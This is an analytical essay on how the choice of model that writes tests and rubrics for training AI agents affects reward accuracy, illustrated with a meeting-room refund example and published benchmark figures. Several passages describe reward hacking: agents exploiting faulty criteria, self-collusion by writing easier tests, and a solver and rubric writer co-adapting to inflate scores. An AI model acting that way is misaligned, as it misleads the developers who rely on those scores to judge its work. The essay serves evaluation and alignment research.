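# Independence versus competence in the models that write an AI agent's success criteria

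## The choice of who writes the success criteria

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and calling other software, and then returns a result. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. The score depends on written success criteria, such as software tests or the items of a grading rubric. Writing these by hand is slow and expensive, so developers can have another language model write them, but they must choose which one. A strong model from the agent's own developer may write good tests but misread a task in the same way as the agent. A weaker model from another developer is less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes but more likely to make different ones.

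### From a task to a reward

An agent might be asked to build a booking service for meeting rooms. Its instructions include the rule that customers who cancel at least 24 hours before the start get their money back. The agent starts with these instructions and a folder of existing code, and over dozens of steps it edits files, runs the program and fixes what breaks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for writing checks automatically, divides such an exercise into a task statement, the starting state of the environment, the trajectory (every message and tool call the agent made) and the final state of the environment. A verifier, which may be a program or a model, then examines some of this evidence and returns pass or fail.

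Success criteria can sensibly require only what the verifier can check from the evidence it sees. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the verifier sees only the repaired code. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, it sees the conversation and the database before and after. Zhang and colleagues rely on the database when the two conflict, because an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without having cancelled it.

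The model in training is the policy. The tests or rubric items that decide its score are the criteria, and the model that writes them is the criterion author. For rubrics, Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the task, y the work, cₖ the k-th criterion, s the score on that criterion, and wₖ its weight. Coding tasks often use a coarser score. In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which describes how Qwen's developers reward coding agents, a whole test suite yields a single pass or fail.

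Training then uses the scores to change the policy's behaviour. In one common method, group relative policy optimization, the policy attempts the same task several times and each attempt is compared with the group's average. An attempt's "advantage" is (R − μ)/σ, where R is its reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the group's standard deviation. Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6, and the update makes the words and commands in the passing attempts more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task.

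This calculation does not use the specification, so if the two attempts passed because of a bad test, training reinforces them as strongly as it would reinforce good work. When the criteria accept wrong work (a false pass), training teaches the mistake, and when they fail correct work (a false rejection), it punishes the right behaviour. *The Verification Horizon* describes both as sources of erroneous learning signals.

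### Why the agent's own tests are poor evidence

Coding agents already write tests as they go, and letting those tests decide the score would take little extra work, but the tests can repeat the agent's mistakes. In the booking service, the agent reads "at least 24 hours before the start" as "on an earlier calendar day". When a customer cancels a Tuesday 09:00 booking on Monday at 20:00, 13 hours ahead, the service pays a refund that the rule does not allow. The agent then writes a test for the refund rule based on the same reading, so the test expects a refund and passes.

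*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the general problem. The builder interprets the specification, derives both the program and the tests from that interpretation, and works until the two agree. If the interpretation is wrong, the program and the tests share the same error. The paper identifies two other weaknesses that can arise even when the builder reads the specification correctly. First, when passing the tests ends the job, the tests act as a reward, and far more programs can pass a finite set of tests than can satisfy the specification. Second, the builder tests only what it thought of.

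Language models make the copying of errors worse because they generate each word based on all the words before it, so faulty code already in a model's context influences the tests it writes next. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, call the result error propagation, where the code and tests are both wrong but consistent with each other.

Measurements of agents' own tests support the suspicion. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend software in successive stages, checks their work against tests that the agents never see. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing also passed the hidden tests, and the figure fell to 24.5% after a failed stage. Comparing attempts at the same task and stage is more informative because it removes differences in difficulty. Attempts whose last self-test passed met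 the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for attempts whose last self-test failed, and this five-point difference is a weak basis for a reward.

When such tests are used in training, a model rewarded for passing tests it also writes can earn more reward by writing easier ones, an incentive that ordinary software work lacks. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, call this self-collusion and avoid it by training two models with opposed aims, one rewarded for code that passes and the other for tests that expose defects. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) raises a related concern about a rubric writer and a solver that share the same weights. If both learn from the reward on the overall task, they can adapt to each other and raise rubric scores without improving the work.

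Having a separate model with its own objective write the success criteria removes the motive for collusion, but separate models can still share misunderstandings. The two models in Code-A1 start as copies of the same trained model, so both inherit whatever it misunderstood.

### Writing criteria, applying them, and judging without any

Discussions of AI graders often conflate three jobs, partly because one model can do all of them. A criterion author writes the criteria the work must satisfy. An evaluator applies criteria that someone else supplied. A judge reads the work and gives a verdict or a preference without fixed criteria.

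Veritas is about writing criteria. On its execution-scored benchmarks, a model is given the task and the starting environment, and must commit to a checking program before any attempt exists and without a reference solution. Running the program afterwards takes no judgement. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is about applying criteria. It uses 2,464 human verdicts on rubric criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks to measure how well models decide whether an agent's deliverables meet a given criterion. *The Verification Horizon* gives an example of judging in its long coding projects, where no predefined test suite could cover the specification. An evaluating agent explores the finished code and decides for itself, over several rounds, what to examine.

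Some systems explicitly use separate models to write and apply the criteria. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), one model writes a rubric from the instruction and a second scores responses against it. The scoring model stays fixed while the rubric writer trains, and the rubric writer is rewarded when the response people preferred scores higher than the other. The paper rightly distinguishes success at this from fidelity to the task, because a rubric can separate two particular answers by an incidental difference and still omit half of what the instruction asked for.

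The jobs need separate names because they go wrong in different ways. An author that misreads the 24-hour rule imposes the same wrong demand on every attempt, thousands of times in a long training run. An evaluator given a correct criterion ("no refund at 13 hours' notice") can err only about whether this particular service meets it. A judge sees all the work, including the agent's confident explanation of why the customer meant calendar days, and that explanation may persuade it. So an experiment that finds models too lenient toward work from their own family is evidence about judges, but it does not show that the same models would write bad tests. Most experiments on related and unrelated checkers test judging, so applying their results to criterion authors requires further argument. The FeatureArc figures above, however, do concern tests that a model wrote.

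### Competence and independence

An author's competence is how fully it covers the task's requirements and how accurately it states the expected results. Full coverage is hard because much of what a task requires is not in its text. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, company policy requires an agent handling a refund to ask for confirmation beforehand and report back afterwards, but the task statement mentions neither. An author that omits those duties will accept work that neglects them, and one that includes them but gets an expected result wrong will reject good work.

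Even capable models write tests that reject correct programs and accept wrong ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from a specification alone and ran the suites against a correct human implementation. The suites accepted it in only 30 to 56% of cases, depending on the model. The study also ran the suites against wrong implementations of the same request, in projects where the model that wrote the suite had itself produced one. Suites by Fable 5, an Anthropic model, accepted the correct program most often (55.9%) but caught just 13.0% of the wrong ones. Those by GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, accepted the correct program less often (42.2%) but caught 83.5% of the wrong ones. The figures for wrong programs come from only seven projects for Fable 5 and twenty for GLM-5.2, so the ranking is shaky. They also don't show whether a suite missed a wrong program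 because it was lenient towards everything or because it contained the same misunderstanding as the code.

Independence concerns that second possibility. It is the degree to which an author's mistakes are unconnected with the policy's. Suppose that author and policy each misread one rule in ten. If the misreadings fall at random, both will misread the same rule about once in a hundred. If they fall on the same confusing sentences, it could be as often as once in ten, even though neither model is any less accurate. Mistakes that coincide more often than they would by chance are called correlated errors. They do most damage when both models also misread the rule in the *same* way, since two different misreadings of a refund clause will usually conflict, and the work will then fail the criteria.

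Models in the same family, meaning those from one developer and one line of development, are likely to make correlated errors because they tend to share training data and methods. Often one has also learned directly from another through distillation, in which a smaller model trains on a larger one's output. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this process for six of the smaller Qwen3 models. They first imitate answers written by larger Qwen3 models. Then they write their own answers, and training moves the probability they assign to each possible next word towards the probability that a larger model assigns. The smaller model picks up the larger model's inclinations in detail, and nothing in the procedure filters out the mistaken ones. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) finds that recent technical reports consistently describe distillation as the standard way to train the smaller members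 of a family. Starting a fresh conversation does not remove these shared influences. Sion and April note that two agents running on one model still share its training data and biases when neither can see the other's work.

An unrelated author, meaning a model from another developer and another line, should share fewer errors with the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models with a common developer or a common architecture agree more often on wrong answers. But unrelated models still learn from overlapping parts of the internet, and some have learned from each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in order to improve their own. A Reuters review of more than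 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output for the same purpose. This extraction may be declining. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the amount of data extracted has fallen by around 90 to 99%, but models already trained on earlier data keep what they learned. A developer that trains a Claude model and picks a DeepSeek model to write the tests may therefore get a less independent reading of the task than it expects.

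Developers also have practical reasons to use their own models, which are readily available and often among the strongest they can use. In the pipeline that *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, an agent invents a task together with a solution and a program that verifies it. If the solution fails, the agent changes the solution or the verifying program until the two agree, and then makes the task harder. This produced 1,827 training environments. The booking agent's problem recurs here, because a solution and a check based on the same misreading agree at the first attempt. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that divides the work among more agents. For coding tasks, one agent sets the points to evaluate, another writes the test code, several more attempt the task, and another looks for mismatches between the tests and the task description. These extra readings can catch careless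 errors. How many shared errors they catch depends on how closely related the agents are, and the description of the pipeline does not name the models behind them.

When a task is built from a real software repair, its tests can be checked against that repair. The Qwen pipeline requires its tests to fail on the code before a human's repair and pass on the code after it. This booking service is an invented task that nobody has built before, so there is no repaired version to run the tests on.

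### Two authors for the booking service

Suppose the developer can choose between two models to write the refund tests. A strong model from the agent's own family would write tests that account for time zones but treat "24 hours before" as "on an earlier calendar day", the same misreading the agent made. A weaker, unrelated model would write tests that apply the 24-hour rule but subtract one clock reading from another even when the customer and the room are in different time zones.

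| Cancellation | Actual notice | Correct outcome | Agent's service | Same-family author expects | Unrelated author expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 20:00, for Tuesday 09:00 in the same city | 13 hours | No refund | Refund | Refund | No refund |
| Monday 11:00 in London, for Tuesday 09:00 in New York | 27 hours | Refund | Refund | Refund | No refund |

The same-family author's tests pass the agent's faulty service on both lines, and they would fail a correct service on the first. The unrelated author's tests catch the agent's mistake, but they would fail a correct service on the second line, where the clocks show 22 hours and the real interval is 27. Neither author is better in every respect, so the question is when the weaker, unrelated author gives the policy the better reward.

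The better choice of author depends on shared errors, task difficulty and exploitation. If the refund rule is the only point in a long specification that the strong author and the agent both get wrong, the strong author's better tests everywhere else may easily outweigh one missed bug. If they both misread every ambiguous sentence, the extra skill helps little, because the tests miss the errors the agent most needs to correct. Harder tasks raise the error rates of the agent and both authors, and it is not obvious in advance whether the mistakes the strong author shares with the agent or the weak author's independent ones grow faster. Training can also introduce new faults. An agent that scores badly on the New York booking can learn to ignore time zones, which it did not do when training began, because the unrelated author's tests reward it. Exploitation means learning to score through gaps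 or errors in the criteria instead of doing the task, and a policy with enough attempts can exploit either author's criteria.

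## How an author's mistakes become wrong rewards

In the booking example, each author wrote one wrong test, but only the same-family author's wrong test rewarded the agent's faulty service. The harm an author does therefore depends on how often its tests are wrong and how often the agent's faulty work passes those wrong tests.

### Omitted, wrong and invented requirements

An author can leave out a requirement, state the wrong expected result for one, or add a requirement that the task does not contain.

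Omissions cause false passes. Suppose the refund tests cover only a customer who cancels a week ahead and one who cancels an hour before a 09:00 start. Both tests have the right expected result. A correct service passes them, but so does the agent's service, which refunds anyone who cancels on an earlier calendar day. Neither test covers a cancellation time for which that rule and the 24-hour rule give different results.

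A wrong expected result in a test causes a false rejection when a correct service fails the test. It also causes a false pass when the agent's service gives the same wrong answer. This happens more easily when fewer answers are possible. If a test checks only whether a refund is due for a cancellation, there is just one wrong answer, so any service that gets that cancellation wrong will pass a wrong test, whatever the reason for its error. If the test checked the amount of a partial refund, two models could both be wrong but give different amounts.

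Invented requirements mostly cause false rejections. The specification for the booking service does not say what the reply to a cancellation should look like, but an author might require it to contain the word "REFUNDED" in capitals. A correct service that replies "refund issued" would then fail. Similarity between the author and the agent may help here, because two models with similar habits are more likely to choose the same unstated convention. The agent's correct work could then pass a test that would reject correct work from someone else.

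| Author's mistake | Test | Correct service | Agent's faulty service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the hours around the deadline | Only a week's notice and an hour's notice | Passes | Passes (false pass) |
| Wrong result that the agent shares | 13 hours' notice, expects a refund | Fails (false rejection) | Passes (false pass) |
| Wrong result that the agent does not share | 27 hours' notice across time zones, expects no refund | Fails (false rejection) | Fails |
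| Invented requirement | Reply must contain "REFUNDED" | Fails unless it happens to comply | Fails unless it happens to comply |

When current models write checks for agent tasks, the checks reject valid solutions more often than they accept invalid ones. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environments of 222 tasks, including customer service and software repair, and had each model write a program that returns pass or fail. They then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, which included valid alternatives to the standard solution and deliberate attempts to cheat the check. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79 to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70% of the valid ones. The researchers built the invalid solutions themselves, so the high rejection rates don't show whether an author's check would catch the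 mistakes of an agent from the same model family.

In a case about cancelled bookings, GPT-5.6-sol, working in OpenAI's Codex tool, wrote a check that required the raw text of the agent's commands to be in JSON, a standard data format, although the task did not require it. The check rejected all 7 valid solutions along with all 20 invalid ones. In a simpler tool, the same model wrote a check that accepted all 7 valid solutions and still rejected the same 20 invalid ones, so the JSON requirement was not needed to reject them. In another case, the author had to identify the office items in a customer's order, but its keyword list left out headphones, and the check rejected all 9 valid solutions.

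The models had tested their checks before submitting them, but often on examples that shared the mistake. Yin and colleagues traced false rejections by 16 faulty checks to specific unjustified conditions. For eight of these checks, the model had tested only solutions that met the condition it had invented. For the other eight, no complete correct solution had passed during the model's testing.

False rejections also cluster. In the records of nine models, 88 to 96% of false rejections came from checks that failed every solution to their task, valid or not. Since the policy learns nothing from a task that every attempt fails, much of the harm from false rejections is wasted tasks. Wasting a task is less harmful than teaching the policy the mistake, although it may still be expensive for a developer who pays for thousands of attempts.

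Studies of ordinary software tests find similar faults. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) examined models that fill in the expected results of tests. It found that StarCoder and GPT-4o sometimes wrote tests that failed correct code, because they added irrelevant checks or made comparisons needlessly complicated. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, cites a study in which 85.5% of failed test runs were due to failed assertions, the lines of a test that compare the actual result with the expected one. Some of those tests may have been correct, because a correct test also fails when the program has a bug, and telling a faulty test from a faulty program requires knowing the right answer.

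### Why revealing tests are harder to get right

An author can avoid wrong expected results by testing only easy cases, but then it omits the hard ones, so a better author may not make fewer mistakes of every kind. To expose a bug in a program that already handles ordinary cancellations, a test must cover an awkward case, such as the London customer with a New York room, and its author must work out the right answer for that case.

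Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, measured this trade-off while developing UTGen, a method for training models to write tests. Their hardest set contains 170 short Python problems, each with a model-written faulty program that passes between 50 and 95% of a hidden test suite, so the bugs are subtle. The test author either sees only the task description and writes a valid test, or also sees the faulty program and must write a test that breaks it. Each test consists of an input and an expected output, which the researchers score separately using a reference solution. The attack rate is the share of tests whose input makes the faulty program and the reference solution give different outputs. Output accuracy is the share whose expected output matches the reference solution's.

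| Model | Author sees | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Description only | 21.8% | 39.8% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Faulty program too | 40.6% | 26.9% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Description only | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Faulty program too | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Description only | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Faulty program too | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
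| GPT-4o | Description only | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o | Faulty program too | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% |

When Qwen2.5 7B tried to break the program, its attack rate rose by 13.5 points and its output accuracy fell by 16.5 points. The share of tests that both broke the program and gave the correct output hardly changed. Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o did not show the trade-off on this set, but DeepSeek-V3, another large model, did. Its attack rate rose from 24.3 to 54.3% while its output accuracy fell from 63.5 to 58.0%. Qwen2.5 32B did show the trade-off on the paper's two other sets. On the broader set of 325 model-written faulty programs, its attack rate rose from 54.6 to 66.9% while its output accuracy fell from 50.2 to 35.6%.

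The cause is uncertain because the comparison changes two things. The author receives a harder assignment, and it also reads faulty code, which can bias its expected results towards the bug. An author that commits to its criteria before any attempt exists resembles one in the description-only condition, where most models in the table stated the right output more often, or about as often, but their tests exposed the bug only about a quarter of the time.

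Training can reduce the trade-off. Prasad and colleagues had a model introduce bugs into working programs and kept tests that revealed the bugs. They ran the original programs to get the expected outputs. After training on these tests, Qwen2.5 7B reached an attack rate of 42.0% and an output accuracy of 58.0%, better than either untrained condition. Filtering has mixed results. Chu and colleagues describe one filter that discards doubtful tests but, at strict settings, also discards useful ones. Another raised the share of valid tests by 7 to 39 points while reducing bug detection by at most two points.

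The share of correct tests alone is a poor measure of an author, because an author that writes only safe tests can score highly and still miss most bugs.

### The margin of a single test

A formula from work on training test writers combines these quantities. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, present CURE, a method in which one model learns to write both programs and tests. For each problem the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the method runs every program on every test. To decide which tests to reward, the researchers needed to know what makes a test useful for telling a correct program from a wrong one. Their answer uses three probabilities:

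- p_u is the chance that a test is correct.
- p01 is the chance that wrong code passes a correct test.
- p00 is the chance that wrong code passes a wrong test.

They also assume that correct code always passes a correct test and always fails a wrong one. Correct code therefore passes a randomly chosen test with probability p_u. Wrong code can pass in two ways, so its probability is p_u·p01 + (1 − p_u)·p00. The margin μ is the difference between the two pass rates:

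μ = p_u − p_u·p01 − (1 − p_u)·p00 = p_u(1 − p01) − (1 − p_u)p00

The term p_u(1 − p01) is the chance that a test is correct and the wrong program fails it. The term (1 − p_u)p00 is the chance that a test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which ranks the wrong program above the correct one. *R2E-Gym* (2025), a study of agents that repair software, calls tests "toxic" when they favour incorrect repairs over correct ones.

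Wang and colleagues consider a developer who ranks a correct program against a wrong one by how many tests each passes. Each test adds 1 to the correct program's lead, subtracts 1 from it or leaves it unchanged, and μ is the average change. They prove that as the number of tests grows, the average lead per test approaches μ, and the chance that the correct program ranks higher approaches 1 if μ is positive, 0 if μ is negative and one half if μ is zero. When μ is negative, extra tests therefore make the wrong choice more certain. When μ is positive, the chance of the right ranking with m tests is at least 1 − exp(−μ²m/8).

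The proof requires the tests to be independent of each other, but an author's tests for one task often are not. An author that reads "24 hours" as "an earlier calendar day" will repeat that mistake in every refund test it writes, so adding more of its tests will average out arithmetic errors but not the misreading.

The three probabilities separate competence from independence fairly well, though not perfectly. p_u measures competence in the narrow sense of stating right answers. p00 rises when author and policy share misreadings, because the policy's wrong answer then passes the author's wrong test. p01 is high whenever an author's correct tests miss the policy's bugs. This can happen because the author has the same blind spots as the policy or because it is not thorough, and p01 is the same in both cases.

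When p00 is low, an author can often be wrong and still rank programs correctly. Setting μ to zero gives the break-even share of correct tests, p00/(1 − p01 + p00). In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward based on the margin and measured a p01 of 36.5% and a p00 of 9.1%. At those rates, the tests rank programs correctly in the long run if more than about 13% of them are correct. A simpler reward, which required only that correct programs pass the test, gave a p01 of 42.2% and a p00 of 14.7%, which raises the break-even share to about 20%. Selection can work in practice even with very inaccurate tests. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, only 7.2% of a small Qwen coding model's tests were correct, yet using them to choose among 16 programs raised the model's accuracy from 6.7% to 9.1% in a single run.

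These low values of p00 are striking because the same model wrote both the programs and the tests. The reason is probably that a typical contest problem has many possible wrong answers, so two errors seldom coincide. Wang and colleagues expect trouble where tests are inaccurate, problem statements are ambiguous or the output is binary. A refund rule that a model can misread and that ends in yes or no meets the last two conditions, so a developer should not expect values as low as those for contest problems.

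The UTGen results show how searching for bugs can raise both terms of the formula. The share of tests that were right and exposed the bug equals p_u(1 − p01). For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 13.5% to 14.7% when the model tried to break the program. Prasad and colleagues do not report p00, but a wrong test can favour the faulty program only on an input where that program errs. The share of tests with such an input and a wrong expected output roughly doubled, from 12.7% to 25.1%. The margin for the bug-seeking tests was therefore between −0.10 and 0.15, depending on how often the wrong expected output matched the faulty program's output.

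### From ranking programs to training a policy

The difference in pass rates that matters when a test ranks finished programs also matters when it is used to train a policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses group relative policy optimization with a pass-or-fail reward that is sometimes wrong. It defines J as the chance that correct work passes minus the chance that wrong work passes, which for a reward based on one test is the margin μ. The average gap in advantage between correct and wrong attempts is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Training shrinks the share of wrong attempts towards zero if J is positive, but increases it until they dominate if J is negative. A smaller positive J mainly slows learning, and at J = 0.5 training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect reward.

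Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by training a small Qwen model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards. No model wrote the success criteria in their experiment. Artificial noise also differs from an author's misreading, which produces the same error whenever the same kind of case comes up.

VerifierBench estimates the margin of a whole check for real authors. Its main score, in percentage points, is the share of valid solutions a check accepts minus the share of invalid ones it fails to reject. The 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1. GPT-6-astra had the highest score, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 54.0 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, at 53.4, so switching to another developer's model need not mean losing much competence. The software the author runs in can matter more than who developed it. Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 66.2 in Anthropic's own coding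 tool, whereas GPT-5.6-sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in OpenAI's. A developer comparing two authors should test both in the setting where they will write the criteria.

### Two authors with the same margin

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a same-family author writes correct tests 90% of the time, and that wrong code passes 50% of that author's correct tests and 60% of the incorrect ones. An unrelated author writes correct tests 70% of the time, and wrong code passes 40% of that author's correct tests and 10% of the incorrect ones.

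| | Same-family author | Unrelated author |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tests (p_u) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wrong code passes a correct test (p01) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Wrong code passes a wrong test (p00) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Correct work passes a test | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Wrong work passes a test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Margin | 0.45 − 0.06 = 0.39 | 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39 |

The two authors tie even though the unrelated one makes three times as many mistakes, because the policy's bugs rarely match those mistakes and the unrelated author's correct tests catch the bugs a little more often. The margin of 0.39 is generous for software repair, where R2E-Gym found that typically fewer than 20% of generated tests could distinguish correct repairs from incorrect ones.

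Small changes break the tie, and some of them matter much more than others:

| Change, from the tie | Same-family margin | Unrelated margin |
|---|---|---|
| p_u falls by 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| p01 rises by 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| p00 rises by 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

A drop in accuracy does more harm with the same-family author, because the policy's wrong code passes most of that author's wrong tests. Its break-even share of correct tests is about 55%, against 14% for the unrelated author. But while the author stays accurate, these passes reduce its margin only slightly. Only a tenth of its tests are wrong, so the margin would be 0.35 if wrong code passed all of them and 0.45 if it passed none. Bugs that its correct tests miss reduce the margin far more. If being in the same family as the policy harms a competent author, it probably does so mainly through shared blind spots.

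The weaker author's margin depends more on independence. If the policy's faulty work also passed 60% of that author's wrong tests, the margin would fall from 0.39 to 0.24. That could happen if the two models learned from the same sources or one learned from the other's output. A developer who accepts a less competent author for its independence, but gets little independence, ends up with the worse reward. How much the errors of unrelated models overlap has to be measured.

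Two authors with equal margins can also differ widely in how often their tests reject correct work. Correct work fails 10% of the same-family author's tests, and wrong work passes 51% of them. For the unrelated author's tests, the figures are 30% and 31%. A developer who mostly fears teaching the policy bad habits would choose the unrelated author, while one whose policy seldom succeeds and needs every success to count would choose the same-family author.

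The two authors differ more when each task is considered separately. If a single test decides the reward for each task, the same-family author gives a margin of 0.5 on nine tasks in ten. On the tenth, its test is wrong and fails all correct work, and the margin is −0.6. The unrelated author gives a margin of 0.6 on seven tasks in ten and −0.1 on the other three. Rad and colleagues' analysis applies to each task separately, so in principle training goes in the wrong direction on more of the unrelated author's tasks, but much more weakly on each.

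### Suites, several bugs and a changing policy

The formula describes a single test, but developers usually run a suite. If the reward depends on how many tests a program passes, the two authors remain nearly tied. With ten independent tests, correct work outscores wrong work 96% of the time under the same-family author and 98% under the unrelated one, which writes fewer toxic tests.

The two authors are no longer tied if a program must pass every test, as in the coding pipeline of Qwen's developers. With five independent tests, correct work passes the whole suite with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, under the same-family author and 0.7⁵, or 17%, under the unrelated one. Wrong work passes 3.5% and 0.3% of the time, respectively, so the same-family author has a much larger margin, about 0.56 compared with 0.17. 83% of the unrelated author's suites contain at least one wrong test and reject every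 correct attempt, much like the VerifierBench checks that accepted nothing.

The same-family author writes fewer defective suites, but they are more likely to reward faulty work. When four tests are correct and one is wrong, only faulty work can pass, and it does so 3.8% of the time with the same-family author and 0.3% with the unrelated one. The agent therefore learns nothing from most of the unrelated author's defective suites.

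Agent tasks also weaken the assumption that correct work always fails a wrong test. That assumption is safe when a problem has one right answer, but an invented requirement can fail some correct solutions and pass others, as with the reply that must contain "REFUNDED". In one software repair in VerifierBench, a check forbade edits to files that the task allowed the agent to change, so correct repairs that changed only other files could still pass. If correct work passes some wrong tests, the real margin is higher than the formula gives, but the reward also favours some correct designs over others for no good reason.

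Treating all wrong code alike is a further simplification. Suppose half of the policy's faulty services have the calendar-day bug, which the same-family author shares, and half have some other bug. Let p01 and p00 be 0.9 and 1 for the shared bug, and 0.1 and 0.2 for the other. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.6 and the overall margin is still 0.39, but the margin is 0.79 for the other bug and −0.01 for the shared one. Extra tests of the same kind will therefore never remove the shared bug.

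Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, guard against this averaging. For selection to be reliable, they require tests to expose the hardest-to-catch wrong program while passing the correct one more often than tests are wrong. This amounts to setting p00 to 1, as if wrong code passed every wrong test. With the illustration's averaged numbers, that assumption leaves the same-family author with 0.35 and the unrelated author with 0.12. The bound is prudent when a developer knows nothing about shared errors, but it leaves out any benefit from the unrelated author's independence.

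The policy also changes during training. In the two-bug case, the same-family author's tests barely penalize the shared calendar-day bug but strongly penalize the other one, so training removes the other one first. A growing share of the remaining faulty attempts then have the calendar-day bug, and the author's margin falls from 0.39 towards −0.01 even though its tests stay the same.

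## How often different models make the same mistakes

The tie between the two authors depended on invented figures, in which wrong work passed 60% of the same-family author's wrong tests but only 10% of the unrelated author's. The closest evidence on whether real models from different developers differ that much comes from experiments in which several people or models do the same job, such as writing the same program or answering the same questions, and researchers count how often they go wrong together. These experiments don't study models that write criteria or judge work.

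### Separate teams, shared mistakes

Software engineers were asking whether separately written programs make the same mistakes decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them give. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

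In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students wrote 27 versions of one program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and were told not to discuss the work. The program reads simulated radar points, checks fifteen conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

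Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times the number expected if failures were independent (about 126, as implied by the published test statistic). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so the distance between the students didn't prevent them.

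Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities, and they believed it caused none of the common faults. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. That mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

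Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the result. Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Extra versions still improved reliability on average in the experiment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, though some of these trios were less reliable than some of the single programs.

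### How uneven difficulty produces coincidences

Programs written by people who never speak to each other can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) formalized this idea in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Of all the programs that programmers might write from one specification, let θ(x) be the share that fail on input x. A program picked at random fails on x with probability θ(x). Two programs picked independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so for any one known input, their failures are independent.

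In use, however, nobody knows which input will come next, so the probabilities have to be averaged over all inputs:

P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. The term (E[θ])² is what independence would predict. The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally hard, so in practice the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

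Suppose programs fail with probability 0.02 on half the inputs and 0.50 on the other half. The average failure probability is 0.26, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.26², or 0.068. The actual probability is (0.02² + 0.50²)/2 = 0.125, nearly twice as high. When one program fails, the input is almost certainly one of the hard ones (25 to 1 odds), which raises the other program's chance of failing from 26% to 48%.

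This derivation does not assume shared training. Two unrelated models would still make correlated errors if the same things were hard for both, so having an unrelated model write the criteria does not remove the overlap that comes from shared difficulty.

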